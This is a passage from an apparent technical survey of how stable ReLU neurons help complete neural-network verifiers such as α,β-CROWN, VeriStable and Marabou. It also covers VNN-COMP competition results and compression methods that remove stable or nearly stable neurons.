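Zhu and colleagues tracked this bound while training small networks to tell the digits 0 and 4 apart, using images reduced to 6 by 6 pixels and r = 0.4. Around training images, test images and random images, the average bound tended to fall during the first several epochs (passes through the training data) and then rise. The trend was clearer for the digit images than for the random ones. These results describe the number of undecided neurons, so a rise could come from more regions or from looser bounds. Zhu and colleagues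 also counted the inputs with no undecided neurons, which is a safer measure because each such input provably has a single region around it.

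## Using stable neurons to verify a network

Verifying a network means determining whether a property of its output holds for every input in a domain. A stable neuron makes this easier because it leaves one case to consider instead of two, which is also why it lowers a region count.

### The verification problem

A verification problem consists of a network, a domain and a condition on the output, such as y > t. For an image classifier, the domain is usually a small box around an image, and the condition is that the correct class keeps the highest score. To prove y > t, a verifier needs a valid lower bound on y that is above t. A single input in the domain with y ≤ t disproves it. Many papers use terms from logic solvers, which search for a violation, so "unsat" means that the property holds and "sat" means that the solver found a counterexample.

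Most complete verifiers first look for a counterexample by following gradients and bound y with one run of bound propagation, because both are quick. If neither settles the question, they search by dividing the problem into cases.

### What a stable neuron saves

A stable neuron needs no 0/1 variable in an MILP. Tjeng and colleagues' classifier has 4,804 ReLUs, but its MILP needed about 121 of these variables for the average test image.

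SMT solvers combine a logic solver with a solver for linear constraints. Reluplex, an early verifier of this kind, first satisfies the linear constraints and then repairs the ReLUs whose outputs do not match their pre-activations. These repairs can loop, so Reluplex splits a ReLU into its two linear cases once it has repaired that ReLU more than a fixed number of times (*Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, 2021). A stable neuron has only one case, so it never needs a split.

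Branch-and-bound verifiers such as α,β-CROWN run bound propagation on the whole problem, split an undecided neuron into on and off cases, and run it again on each case. A stable neuron never needs to be split, and its linear relaxation is exact, so it adds no error to any bound. The exact relaxation can matter more, because tighter bounds may finish the proof before the verifier has split many neurons.

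If U neurons are unstable, a search that splits all of them ends with up to 2^U cases. For 121 unstable neurons, that is about 2.7 × 10^36. Xiao and colleagues expect a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them unstable, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs, all unstable.

### A worked proof

Suppose we want to prove that the worked network's output stays above −0.75 on the unit square. Its true minimum is −0.5, at (1, 0), so the property holds. After removing the stable neurons, we have

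y = x1 + x2 + 1.5 − 2B − 2R, with R = ReLU(B + C − 0.5).

B and R have negative coefficients, so a lower bound on y needs their chords. With the exact bounds −0.5 and 0.5 on R's pre-activation, R's chord is (B + C)/2, which gives

y ≥ x1 + x2 + 1.5 − 3B − C.

Substituting the chords of B and C gives y ≥ −x1 + 2·x2. The minimum of this bound is −1.0, which is too low, so we have to split.

We assume that a split replaces the chosen neuron with its exact formula and leaves the bounds on all other neurons unchanged. We also minimise over the whole square, ignoring the limits that the split places on the inputs. Enforcing those limits would not make any of the failed bounds below succeed, because each one fails at (1, 0), which satisfies the limits.

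The table gives the lower bound on y in each case, first with the exact bounds on R and then with the interval bounds, −0.5 and 1.5.

| Case | Exact bounds on R | Interval bounds on R |
|---|---|---|
| No split | −1.0 | −1.75 |
| B off | 1.5, proved | 1.5, proved |
| B on | −1.0 | −1.75 |
| B on, C off | −0.5, proved | −1.0 |
| B on, C on | −0.5, proved | −1.0 |
| B on, C off, R off | not needed | 0.5, proved |
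| B on, C off, R on | not needed | −0.5, proved |
| B on, C on, R off | not needed | 0.5, proved |
| B on, C on, R on | not needed | −0.5, proved |

With exact bounds on R, three cases cover the square: B off, B on with C off, and B on with C on. With interval bounds, we also have to split R, and the proof has five cases. R is unstable either way, so the two extra cases come only from the looser bounds.

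Splitting B first was a poor choice. At (1, 0), the pre-activations of B and R are at the top of their exact ranges, where a chord meets the ReLU and adds no error. C's pre-activation is 0 at that point, and its chord is 0.5 too high, which accounts for the whole gap between −1.0 and −0.5. Splitting C first gives a bound of −0.5 in both cases and finishes the proof. With interval bounds on R, splitting R and then C takes three cases instead of five. Neither of these shorter proofs splits B, although B is unstable.

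### Why searches rarely reach the worst case

A search closes a case as soon as its bound is good enough, no matter how many neurons are still undecided. Closing a case after j splits settles up to 2^(U−j) on/off combinations at once. In the worked proof, the bound for the case where B is off settles four of the eight combinations.

Some combinations also contain no inputs, such as B off, C off and R on, since R can be on only if B or C is on. Other neurons cross zero so narrowly, or affect the output so little, that the search can finish without splitting them.

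Using stable neurons doesn't remove the exponential worst case. The SAT ReLU problems in the VNN-COMP competition encode random logic formulas as ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Each formula has up to 100 variables and 500 clauses, and its network has at most 700 hidden neurons. A verifier that always solved such problems quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly, and most computer scientists think no algorithm can.

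### Neurons that become stable during the search

Fixing one neuron as on or off can make another stable within that case. In the upper half of the unit square, where x2 ≥ 0.5, B and C are both unstable. If B is on, then x1 ≥ x2 ≥ 0.5, so x1 + x2 − 1 ≥ 0 and C is stably active. A search that detects this after fixing B as on has one case left instead of two.

Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, built a verifier called VeriStable around this effect. It extends NeuralSAT, a verifier that borrows its search method from logic solvers. At a point in the search where some neurons already have a fixed state, VeriStable does the following:

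1. It writes the network as an MILP with those states filled in, which removes their 0/1 variables.
2. It ranks the remaining neurons and picks up to 64 whose lower or upper bound is closest to zero, because a small improvement may be enough to settle them.
3. It uses a solver to tighten the bound nearer zero, and then the other bound only if the neuron is still undecided.
4. It fixes any neuron that has become stable and continues the search.

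The step is useful even when the solver does not finish, because VeriStable only needs better bounds. In a four-neuron example from Duong and colleagues, the solver raises one neuron's lower bound from −0.16 to 0, which makes that neuron stably active. The lower bound on the output margin then rises from −0.1663 to −0.0942 before any split.

They tested the parts of VeriStable on 51 hard problems with MNIST classifiers, limiting each problem to 900 seconds. In the table below, a restart begins the search again in a different order while keeping the information already learned.

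| Configuration | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 867 s |
| With stabilisation | 6 | 833 s |
| With parallel search | 14 | 713 s |
| With parallel search and restarts | 17 | 741 s |
| With parallel search and stabilisation | 38 | 431 s |
| With all three | 48 | 330 s |

Stabilisation alone solved only two more problems, but adding it to the parallel version raised the number solved from 14 to 38. Duong and colleagues explain that stabilisation narrows the search tree, so a parallel search, which processes many cases at once, covers more of it. The share of neurons stabilised at each call was low on average but varied widely. It was highest early in the search, when fixing a neuron removes the most cases from the search.

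On the same 51 problems, α,β-CROWN solved 40 and another verifier, MN-BaB, solved 20. This comparison favours VeriStable, because Duong and colleagues discarded every problem that α,β-CROWN or MN-BaB could solve within 200 seconds. Their wider test added four sets of problems from the 2022 competition, on aircraft collision avoidance and image classification. Across all five sets, VeriStable solved 576 problems and α,β-CROWN 565, so VeriStable had a large advantage only on the problems selected for difficulty.

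### Why a verifier's list may not be reusable

A verifier may fix neurons during a search that are not stable over the whole domain. It searches only for inputs that violate the property, so it can add the violation as a constraint. VeriStable does this by including the property in its MILP. In the worked proof, y ≥ 1.5 whenever B is off, so any input with y ≤ −0.75 must have B on. The verifier can therefore fix B as on for the rest of the search, although B is off on half of the square.

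The proof remains correct because it concerns only violating inputs. But using the same list to shrink the network would change its output.

### Tightening bounds inside the search

Our worked proof kept R's bounds fixed after each split, as many verifiers do to save time, but this can add cases. If R starts with interval bounds, recomputing them by backward substitution after fixing B and C would lower R's upper bound from 1.5 to 0.5 in both open cases, so both would close without a split on R.

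*Clip-and-Verify* gets some of this benefit without a full recomputation by reusing the stored linear lower and upper bounds on each neuron. If a case fixes a neuron as on, its pre-activation is at least zero, so its linear upper bound must be too. This is a linear constraint on the input, which the method uses in two ways.

Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box to the smallest box that contains every input satisfying the constraint. In the upper half of the square, fixing B as on requires x1 ≥ x2, so x1 is at least 0.5. The box shrinks to the upper right quarter, where the stored function x1 + x2 − 1 has a minimum of 0, which proves that C is stably active.

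Sometimes the constraint cuts off a corner without shrinking the box. On the full unit square, fixing C as on requires x1 + x2 ≥ 1, but each input can still take any value from 0 to 1. Complete clipping handles this by minimising a neuron's linear function directly under the constraint. To minimise a·x + c over a box, subject to g·x + h ≤ 0, it maximises over a single number β ≥ 0 the minimum over the box of

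a·x + c + β(g·x + h).

For a fixed β, the inner minimum has a simple formula. As β varies, this minimum is a concave, piecewise linear function, so its maximum lies at β = 0 or at a point where two pieces meet. For A's pre-activation, x1 + x2 + 1, with C on, the constraint is 1 − x1 − x2 ≤ 0. Setting β = 1 cancels both inputs and gives a lower bound of 2, compared with 1 from the box alone.

When there are several constraints, the method optimises one β at a time on the GPU. It took 0.0028 seconds per round, compared with 2.47 seconds for a commercial LP solver that stopped after ten iterations, and its bounds were about as accurate.

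The paper tested the method inside α,β-CROWN. On three sets of problems that α,β-CROWN solves by splitting the input, complete clipping cut the number of cases by 96, 79 and 52 per cent. Total time fell from 115 to 84 seconds on one set and from 281 to 169 on another. On the third it rose from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds, because the extra work on each case took more time than having fewer cases saved. Relaxed clipping was the better choice for that set.

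On image classifiers, where the verifier splits neurons, adding complete clipping to the basic version of α,β-CROWN raised the number of verified problems from 119 to 126 on CIFAR-100 and from 135 to 140 on TinyImageNet. It made a larger difference on a stability proof for a quadrotor controller. The verifier had not finished after three days without clipping, but with complete clipping it finished in about 22 hours, after 1.1 billion cases.

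### Choosing the next neuron and the next case

The worked proof needed between two and five cases, depending partly on which neuron we split first. Verifiers therefore use a heuristic to rank the undecided neurons. BaBSR, a widely used heuristic, estimates from the current bounds how much each split would help. FSB tries one split on each of BaBSR's best candidates and keeps the most useful. *Learning to Split* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to guide the choice.

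*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* tries two levels of splits for each candidate, but only near the top of the search tree, where a bad choice matters most. One of its scores counts how many undecided neurons become stable. If a split makes *a* neurons stable in one case and *b* in the other, the score is *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1). A split that makes five neurons stable in each case scores about 2.3, while one that makes nine stable in one case and one in the other scores about 0.8.

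The results depend on the verifier. In Marabou, a CPU-based verifier from the SMT family, lookahead raised the number of solved problems from 30 to 47 on one benchmark and from 82 to 94 on another. On several sets of MNIST classifiers the number barely changed, and in two comparisons it fell slightly. In α,β-CROWN, which already used FSB, lookahead solved two more problems in total and cut the time on problems that needed a search by roughly 15 to 24 per cent.

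Trying out splits can also prove that a neuron is stable everywhere. If a neuron is off both when B is off and when B is on, it is always off. The three-case proof for Q in the section on exact methods does this with two levels of splits.

The lookahead paper applies this rule in Marabou and calls it unsound with CROWN, because CROWN's bounds can become looser after a split. Looser bounds can make the rule useless, but it remains sound because each set of bounds is valid for its own case, so a range that covers both sets is valid for the whole domain. Davis and Wu (2026) prove this for any sound bounding method, including CROWN, in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*.

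Davis and Wu use trial splits mainly to collect facts. Their verifier fixes each undecided neuron as on and then as off, runs a quick bounding pass each time, and records which other neurons this forces on or off. On the upper half of the unit square, it would record that if B is on, C is on, and therefore that if C is off, B is off. A logic solver combines these facts during the search and closes any case that contradicts them. They implemented the method in Marabou and α,β-CROWN and proved up to 34 per cent more problems.

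Verifiers can also learn from cases they have already closed. If no violating input produces a given combination of neuron states, the verifier records that combination as a conflict. On the unit square, B off, C off and R on is such a combination, so a verifier that has recorded it can fix R as off whenever B and C are both off. A neuron that is stable over the domain gives the shortest possible conflict, a single state.

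A conflict remains valid when the domain shrinks or the property becomes weaker (for example, y > −1 instead of y > −0.75), because every violation in the new problem was also a violation in the old one. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) uses this for tasks that require many related proofs, such as finding the largest safe box around an image. Keeping the conflicts from earlier proofs made Marabou up to 1.9 times faster.

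The order in which a verifier examines the cases matters mostly when the property is false, because the search can then stop at the first counterexample, whereas proving a true property requires ruling out a counterexample in every case. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, start with the cases that seem most likely to contain a counterexample. They report speed-ups of up to 25 times on MNIST and 80 times on CIFAR-10, with the clearest gains on false properties.

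### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP gives the most direct comparison of complete verifiers, because the organisers run all the tools themselves on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools competing on 24 sets with 3,373 problems. The table shows the four best tools in the main track and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool.

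| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | none |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | none |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN won, as it had in 2025, and solved about 94 per cent of the problems. Vibecheck, a new tool, came close behind. Its developers created it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, and it combines bound propagation, MILP solving and a GPU-based search. NeuralSAT, whose entry lists the VeriStable paper among its references, came fourth. Each wrong answer cost 150 points, against 10 points for a correct one.

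SuperSimple uses gradients to look for a counterexample and then runs CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting into cases. It found 85 per cent as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27 per cent as many proofs, so case splitting matters mainly for proving properties that hold. The difference may be partly because SuperSimple took part in only 17 of the sets.

The scores do not show how much any tool gains from finding stable neurons, because the tools also differ in their bounds, their heuristics and how carefully their developers tuned them for each set of problems.

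The organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. Earlier editions allowed small violations of the input limits, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample slightly outside them. The 2026 rules require the input to satisfy the limits exactly and allow an error of up to 0.0001 only in the output. A counterexample that relies on this error cannot count against a tool that proved the property.

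### What the number of unstable neurons leaves out

Extra unstable neurons make a network harder to verify, even when its function stays the same. One set of competition problems comes from ReluSplitter, a program that takes a network and a property and makes some of the network's stable neurons unstable without changing the function. The organisers of this set allowed three times as long for the altered networks.

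The worked network shows how such a change can do harm. A is stably active, and its output x1 + x2 + 1 equals

2 + ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2).

Replacing A with this formula turns one stable neuron into two unstable ones. The network still computes the same function, but the relaxation of the two new neurons can be too low by 0.5. The starting lower bound on y then falls from −1.0 to −1.5, and splitting C alone no longer proves that y > −0.75.

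The number of unstable neurons is a much weaker guide to verification difficulty when comparing different problems, because it doesn't reflect how close the property is to failing. On the unit square, with the same three unstable neurons and exact bounds on R, proving y > −1.25 takes no split and proving y > −0.75 takes one. Evaluating the network at (1, 0) is enough to show that y > −0.5 is false.

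The number also doesn't reflect differences between unstable neurons. B needed no split in our shortest proofs because its chord was exact at the point that mattered, while C's chord had its largest error there. An unstable neuron with a tiny weight into the next layer can have almost no effect on the output bound.

The size of the domain also affects how far each neuron's pre-activation extends past zero. B and C are unstable both on the whole square and in the box of radius 0.2 around (0.2, 0.5). But in the box their pre-activations range only from −0.7 to 0.1, so their chords are at most 0.0875 above the ReLU, compared with 0.5 on the square.

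Even so, a larger box does not always mean a harder problem when the networks differ. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers to be easy to verify and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 properties for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. About 5 per cent of runs hit the limit. For the two CIFAR-10 networks with a radius of 2/255, 6.6 and 14.3 per cent of runs did so, compared with about 1.3 per cent for each of the two CIFAR-10 networks with a radius of 8/255. These lower shares do not show that larger boxes are easier, because each network was trained for its own radius and far fewer images had a provable property at the larger radius.

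Few counts of unstable neurons have been published for the competition's problems. The 2026 report describes the networks by their parameters and input dimensions. *Clip-and-Verify* gives one example, a network in which 800 to 1,600 of the 6,244 hidden neurons (about 13 to 26 per cent) are unstable. Like other published counts, this one may include neurons that have not been proved either stable or unstable.

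### Splitting the input instead

Some verifiers cut the input box into smaller boxes instead of splitting neurons. Each cut tightens the bounds on every neuron and may make many of them stable. The number of neurons then matters less than the number of inputs. Halving every side of the box produces 4 boxes for two inputs and 32 for five, but 2^784 for a 784-pixel MNIST image.

According to Duong and colleagues, α,β-CROWN uses input splitting for networks with few inputs and neuron splitting for the rest. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks each have 300 hidden neurons and five inputs, so they suit input splitting. The original verification runs on them took from seconds to days, and some did not finish. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per property.

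Splitting the input can work less well than splitting on a neuron, even with only two inputs. If we cut the unit square into quarters, B becomes stably active in the lower right quarter, which contains (1, 0). C's line passes through (1, 0), so C stays unstable in every box that has this point as its lower right corner, however small the box is. With exact bounds on the hidden neurons, the lower bound on y in that quarter is −0.75, which is not enough to prove that y > −0.75. A single split on C proves the property on the whole square.

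## Removing stable and nearly stable neurons from a trained network

A verifier can skip stable neurons, but they stay in the network, and the verifier has to find them again for each image. If neurons are stable over every valid input, we can rewrite the network once and use the smaller version from then on. Some rewrites preserve the output exactly on valid inputs. Others also remove neurons that occasionally switch between active and inactive, which changes the function.

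### Deleting, merging and folding

Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020), in *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, call two networks locally equivalent if they give the same output for every input in a domain. Their procedure, LEO (Lossless Expressiveness Optimization), classifies neurons with MILPs and then shrinks the hidden layers from first to last:

1. Delete every neuron with a constant output, including every stably inactive one. A neuron whose incoming weights are all zero may output a positive constant, and LEO moves that constant into the next layer's biases.
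2. Keep a stably active neuron if its weights are linearly independent of those of the stably active neurons already kept in the layer. Otherwise, merge it into them.
3. If only stably active neurons remain in a layer, fold the layer by connecting its two neighbours directly.
4. If the only neuron left in a layer has a constant output, the whole network is constant on the domain, so replace it with that constant.

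Merging works because a stably active neuron outputs its weighted sum. Suppose neuron i has weights w_i = Σ α_k w_k, where the sum runs over the kept neurons. Its output is then

h_i = Σ α_k h_k + (b_i − Σ α_k b_k).

For each next-layer neuron with weight v on neuron i, LEO adds α_k·v to that neuron's weight on each kept neuron k, and adds v times the bracketed expression to its bias. If the first layer of the worked network also contained E = ReLU(2·x1 + 2·x2 + 3), E would equal 2A + 1 on the unit square. LEO would delete E, add 2v to the weight on A and add v to the bias. The paper's pseudocode has a plus sign inside the brackets, which would give 2A + 5, but its proof has the correct minus sign.

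A layer fed by m neurons or inputs can keep at most m stably active neurons, because at most m weight vectors of length m can be linearly independent. This limit matters for narrow networks, but a first layer of 100 neurons fed by 784 pixels can keep all its stably active neurons unless training has made their weight vectors linearly dependent.

On the worked network over the unit square, LEO deletes D and Q. It keeps A and P because each is the only stably active neuron in its layer, so it has nothing to merge into. Neither layer folds, because B, C and R are unstable. The hidden neurons fall from seven to five and the connections, including those with zero weight, from 23 to 14. The share of connections removed is larger because deleting a neuron removes both its incoming and its outgoing connections.

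A and P act linearly, but the second layer uses the value x1 + x2 + 1, and an ordinary layered network has no direct connection from the inputs to the second layer. The short formula in the first section removes A and P by feeding the inputs directly to the output. In the box of radius 0.1 around (0.2, 0.5), where all seven neurons are stable, LEO folds both layers and leaves y = x1 + x2 + 1.5. Serra and colleagues expect folding only on very small domains like this one.

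LEO++, from the 2021 paper by Serra and colleagues, takes the complete list of stable neurons from their ISA search and processes each layer once instead of neuron by neuron. It first checks whether the whole layer is stably inactive, then whether the whole layer is stable and can be folded. It merges the stably active neurons and deletes the stably inactive ones only if both checks fail, which avoids merging neurons in a layer it is about to fold. It needs no special rule for neurons with zero weights, because a zero vector is a linear combination of any other vectors and so the merging step removes these neurons too.

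Let W and b be the weights and biases of the layer to be folded, V and c those of the next layer, and S a diagonal matrix with 1 for each stably active neuron and 0 for each stably inactive one. The single layer that replaces both has weights V·S·W and biases V·S·b + c. Code that overwrites V with the new weights before computing the new biases will get the biases wrong.

### How much exact compression removes

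In 2020, Serra and colleagues trained MNIST classifiers with two hidden layers of equal width, with and without an ℓ1 penalty. Each reported result is an average over 31 networks.

| Width of each layer | ℓ1 penalty | Test accuracy (%) | Neurons removed, layers 1 and 2 | Share removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | none | 96.68 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.0002 | 97.24 | 1.2 and 3.0 | 8.3 |
| 25 | 0.001 | 95.76 | 5.7 and 5.1 | 22 |
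| 50 | none | 97.62 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.0002 | 97.81 | 7.6 and 7.5 | 15.1 |
| 50 | 0.001 | 96.05 | 16.9 and 12.5 | 29.4 |
| 100 | none | 98.00 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 98.14 | 18.6 and 11.1 | 14.9 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 97.14 | 36.7 and 24.9 | 30.8 |

Without the penalty, LEO removed nothing. The mild penalty improved accuracy and let LEO remove 8 to 15 per cent of the neurons.

The stronger penalty doubled or nearly tripled the share of neurons removed, but it left the networks of width 100 larger and less accurate than networks of width 50 trained with the mild penalty. The wider networks kept about 138 neurons and reached 97.14 per cent accuracy, while the narrower ones kept about 85 and reached 97.81 per cent. A high compression rate can simply mean that the penalty damaged the network, so comparing the result with a smaller network trained from the start is a useful check.

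With ISA, Serra and colleagues could test wider and deeper networks. In sufficiently large MNIST classifiers that matched the accuracy of unregularised ones, they removed around 20 per cent of the neurons and 40 per cent of the connections. On CIFAR-10, they removed up to 56 per cent of the connections with penalties that did not reduce accuracy. Without the penalty, they could again remove very little.

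The penalty improved accuracy in 17 of the 21 tested combinations of data set and architecture, and in 14 of those 17 the more accurate networks also had neurons to remove. The 14 include all seven MNIST architectures and every CIFAR architecture with more than two hidden layers, but only one of the CIFAR architectures with two hidden layers.

Magnitude pruning, the usual alternative, deletes the connections with the smallest weights. Serra and colleagues found that, for every architecture and penalty they tested, it would keep some connections of stably inactive neurons until it had deleted about 99 per cent of all connections, even though these neurons always output zero. When it deleted as many connections as exact compression did, it missed on average 18 per cent of the connections that exact compression removed.

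Weight size is a poor predictor of whether a neuron ever turns on. In the worked network, D's weights are as large as B's, and only its bias of −2 keeps it off. Deleting the connections with the smallest weights also changes the function, often more for some classes than for others, and usually requires retraining. Exact compression leaves the function unchanged and needs no retraining.

### Reducing a network before verifying it

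Stable neurons are far more common in a small box around one image, so a network can shrink much more when the only goal is to verify it there. The difficulty is the format, because many verifiers read only plain layered networks, without direct connections that skip a layer. Zhong and colleagues therefore replace the stably active neurons in a layer with a smaller set of new ones:

1. Run CROWN on the box and delete every neuron it proves inactive.
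2. For each neuron in the next layer, add up what it receives from all the stably active neurons. The total is an affine function of the previous layer's outputs.
3. Create one new neuron to compute each total, and connect it with weight 1 to the next-layer neuron that needs it.
4. If a total can be negative, add a constant that keeps it at zero or above on the box, and subtract the constant in the next layer.

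One example network has two inputs between −1 and 1, five hidden neurons and two outputs. One hidden neuron is inactive, three are active and one is undecided. The three active neurons together contribute x1 − x2 + 1 to the first output and 3·x1 + x2 + 7 to the second. The first contribution can fall to −1, which a ReLU would change to 0, so its new neuron computes x1 − x2 + 2 and the output subtracts 1. Removing the inactive neuron and replacing the three active ones with two new ones leaves three hidden neurons instead of five.

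Replacing a layer's stably active neurons takes at most as many new neurons as the next layer has. The method therefore starts at the last hidden layer, which feeds only a few outputs, and works back towards the input. It does not make the example network smaller, because each layer there has only one stably active neuron.

Adding a constant also lets a value pass through a ReLU unchanged, and Zhong and colleagues use this to turn networks with skip connections into plain layered ones. They tested the reduction with three verifiers, each on some or all of the 12 image classifiers from their comparison of CROWN and α-CROWN.

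| Verifier | Properties proved on the original networks | Properties proved on the reduced networks | Average speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 335 | 346 | 1.52 times |
| VeriNet | 81 | 102 | 1.65 times |
| PRIMA | 61 | 98 | 1.99 times |

Much of the gain in proved properties came from a few networks. VeriNet proved 21 more properties, 18 of them on two networks that it could not read in their original form. PRIMA proved 37 more, 21 of them on two CIFAR-100 networks where it had previously run out of time on every property.

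For α,β-CROWN, the speed-up was small compared with the reduction in network size, which averaged 10.6 times. The speed-up was 1.12 times on a network that shrank by a factor of about 1.5, and 2.52 times on one that shrank by a factor of about 40. α,β-CROWN never splits stable neurons, so removing them mainly makes each bounding pass faster. Zhong and colleagues also turn convolutional layers into fully connected ones, which can be slower to compute.

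The reduction takes at most a few seconds per box, so it is most useful for large networks and hard properties. The reduced network is valid only for the box it was built for, and it matches the original exactly only in exact arithmetic.

### Treating rarely switching neurons as stable

Exact methods become too slow on large networks, but running the training set through a network takes seconds. Serra and colleagues tested treating a neuron as stable, without proof, if it holds one state on the whole training set. This marked 31.93 per cent of the neurons in their MNIST classifiers as stable, 40.86 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 41.98 per cent on CIFAR-100. On the test set, 1.16, 0.60 and 1.19 per cent of these neurons, respectively, switched state.

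These error rates are low, but they were measured on test images, which resemble the training images. Someone searching for an input that breaks the network will look elsewhere in the domain, where more of the marked neurons may switch. The rates also count neurons rather than wrong answers, so they do not show how much the output changes when a marked neuron switches.

Xiao and colleagues also remove neurons that do switch on the training set, but rarely. If a neuron is on for fewer than 10 per cent of the training images, they replace it with zero, and if it is off for fewer than 10 per cent, they replace its ReLU with the identity. They call this ReLU pruning. On an MNIST classifier trained to withstand changes of 0.1 per pixel, it had these effects:

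| | Before ReLU pruning | After ReLU pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.99% | 98.94% |
| Images proved robust within 120 seconds | 89.13% | 91.58% |
| Average solving time | 11.71 s | 6.43 s |

The threshold is based on how often a neuron switches, not how much its output matters when it does. About 9 per cent of the MNIST training images show a five, so a neuron that turned on only for fives would fall below the threshold. The small change in overall accuracy suggests the pruning removed few such neurons, but per-class accuracy would be a better check.

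Linear functions other than zero and the identity can also replace a ReLU. *Linearity Grafting* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) substitutes lines for ReLUs that contribute little to accuracy but make verification harder, then trains the slope and intercept of each line to recover accuracy.

In the worked network, R's pre-activation z ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 over the unit square. Replacing R with either zero or z gives an error of up to 0.5. Replacing it with the line z/2 + 0.125 reduces the maximum error to 0.125, and a verifier still doesn't have to split cases for R.

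### Shifting biases until neurons stop switching

The 2026 method of Plate and colleagues changes a nearly stable neuron's bias instead of its activation function. It is meant for networks that stand in for a complicated process inside a larger optimisation problem. The method first deletes the neurons that bounds prove inactive, and then works through the layers as follows:

1. Run a large random sample of inputs from the domain, for example 20,000 points, through the network and record the share on which each neuron is on.
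2. Select the neurons that are on for at most 10 per cent of the sample.
3. Lower each selected neuron's bias until its largest pre-activation on the sample is just below zero, by a margin of 0.000001.
4. Skip any neuron whose largest pre-activation is more than 30 per cent of the range between its smallest and largest sampled values, so that no bias moves too far.
5. Calculate the average change in each shifted neuron's output, multiply it by the neuron's outgoing weights, and subtract the result from the next layer's biases.
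6. Recompute the next layer's values and bounds, and repeat.

The method then deletes the neurons it has switched off and merges similar neurons. Finally, it applies the same steps to neurons that are on for at least 90 per cent of the sample, raising each neuron's bias until its smallest sampled pre-activation is just above zero.

Raising the bias of Q in the worked network from −1.2 to −0.9 makes its pre-activation run from −0.9 to 0.1 and turns it on in about 5 per cent of the unit square, mostly near the edge x1 = 1. Making Q always off takes a shift of about 0.1, which is within the limit of 0.3, so the method lowers the bias to about −1.0 and deletes the neuron. It then adds the average lost output, about 0.0026, to the bias of y. This makes the average error zero, but the error along the edge x1 = 1 is still about 0.097.

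The merging step applies to pairs of neurons in the same layer whose outputs on the sample have a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 after subtracting each neuron's average. The two neurons' on/off states must also differ on no more than 5 per cent of the sample. The step deletes one neuron of the pair, approximates its output as a multiple of the other's plus a constant, and adjusts the next layer's weights and biases to match. LEO merges only stably active neurons with exactly dependent weights, whereas this step also merges unstable neurons whose outputs are only approximately proportional.

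The paper contains several errors that affect implementation. The formula for the bias shift has a plus sign where it should have a minus, as in the pseudocode, because a plus would push a neuron that is almost always on towards off. The pseudocode counts a neuron as on if its output is at least zero, which is true of every ReLU neuron, so the test should be whether the output is above zero. The same error makes the printed check on shared states always pass. After a merge, the bias correction should use the outgoing weights of the deleted neuron, not those of the kept one.

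### How many regions the method removes, and at what cost

Plate and colleagues illustrate the method on a small network with random weights and two hidden layers. Switching off the neurons that are almost always off reduces the number of linear regions from 107 to 75, merging reduces it to 65, and fixing the neurons that are almost always on reduces it to 44. The final network's outputs match the original's with an R² of 0.998, where 1 would be a perfect match.

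The reduction was smaller on trained networks. These networks had five layers of 25 neurons and were trained to approximate the peaks function, a standard test function of two inputs. Each network's output was then minimised. The table shows averages over five networks trained without regularisation. The pruned networks had 20 per cent of their neurons removed, chosen by weight size, and were then briefly retrained. The student networks are the same size as the pruned ones and were trained from scratch to imitate the original.

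| Network | Mean absolute error | Regions | Preparation | Solving time | Solving time with LP bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.023 | 6,717 | none (1.2 s for LP bounds) | 146.5 s | 49.3 s |
| Region-reduced | 0.101 | 5,670 | 2.7 s | 49.3 s | 20.3 s |
| Pruned | 0.437 | 5,154 | about 92 s | 31.7 s | 10.0 s |
| Student | 0.035 | 4,321 | about 765 s | 20.6 s | 5.9 s |

The method removed 16 per cent of the regions, and the error more than quadrupled. Solving was three times faster, but tightening the original network's bounds with linear programs gave the same speed-up without changing the function. Combining the two was faster still. The student was more accurate and quicker to solve, but training it took longer than solving the original problem, so it saves time only if we use the network many times.

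With ℓ1 regularisation, the method removed 18 per cent of the regions and raised the error from 0.020 to 0.078. Solving was about twice as fast with LP bounds but no faster with the default bounds.

The gains were larger on hard problems. For a network with eight layers of 30 neurons that models biomass gasification, trained without regularisation, the solver finished none of the five original problems within two hours. It finished all five with the region-reduced networks. When it also had the LP bounds, it took under a minute on average, including the time to reduce the networks. The mean error rose from 0.0011 to 0.0022.

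The largest test was a superstructure problem, which chooses the processes and operating conditions of a plant making aviation fuel. It contains three networks and has 14 scenarios. With regularised networks, the region-reduced versions cut solving time by about 40 per cent for one hidden layer and 50 per cent for two, based on the geometric means of the time ratios. The arithmetic mean times fell by less, from 91.2 to 65.5 seconds for one layer and from 113.4 to 69.8 seconds for two. The optimal costs differed from the baseline by about 0.3 per cent on average.

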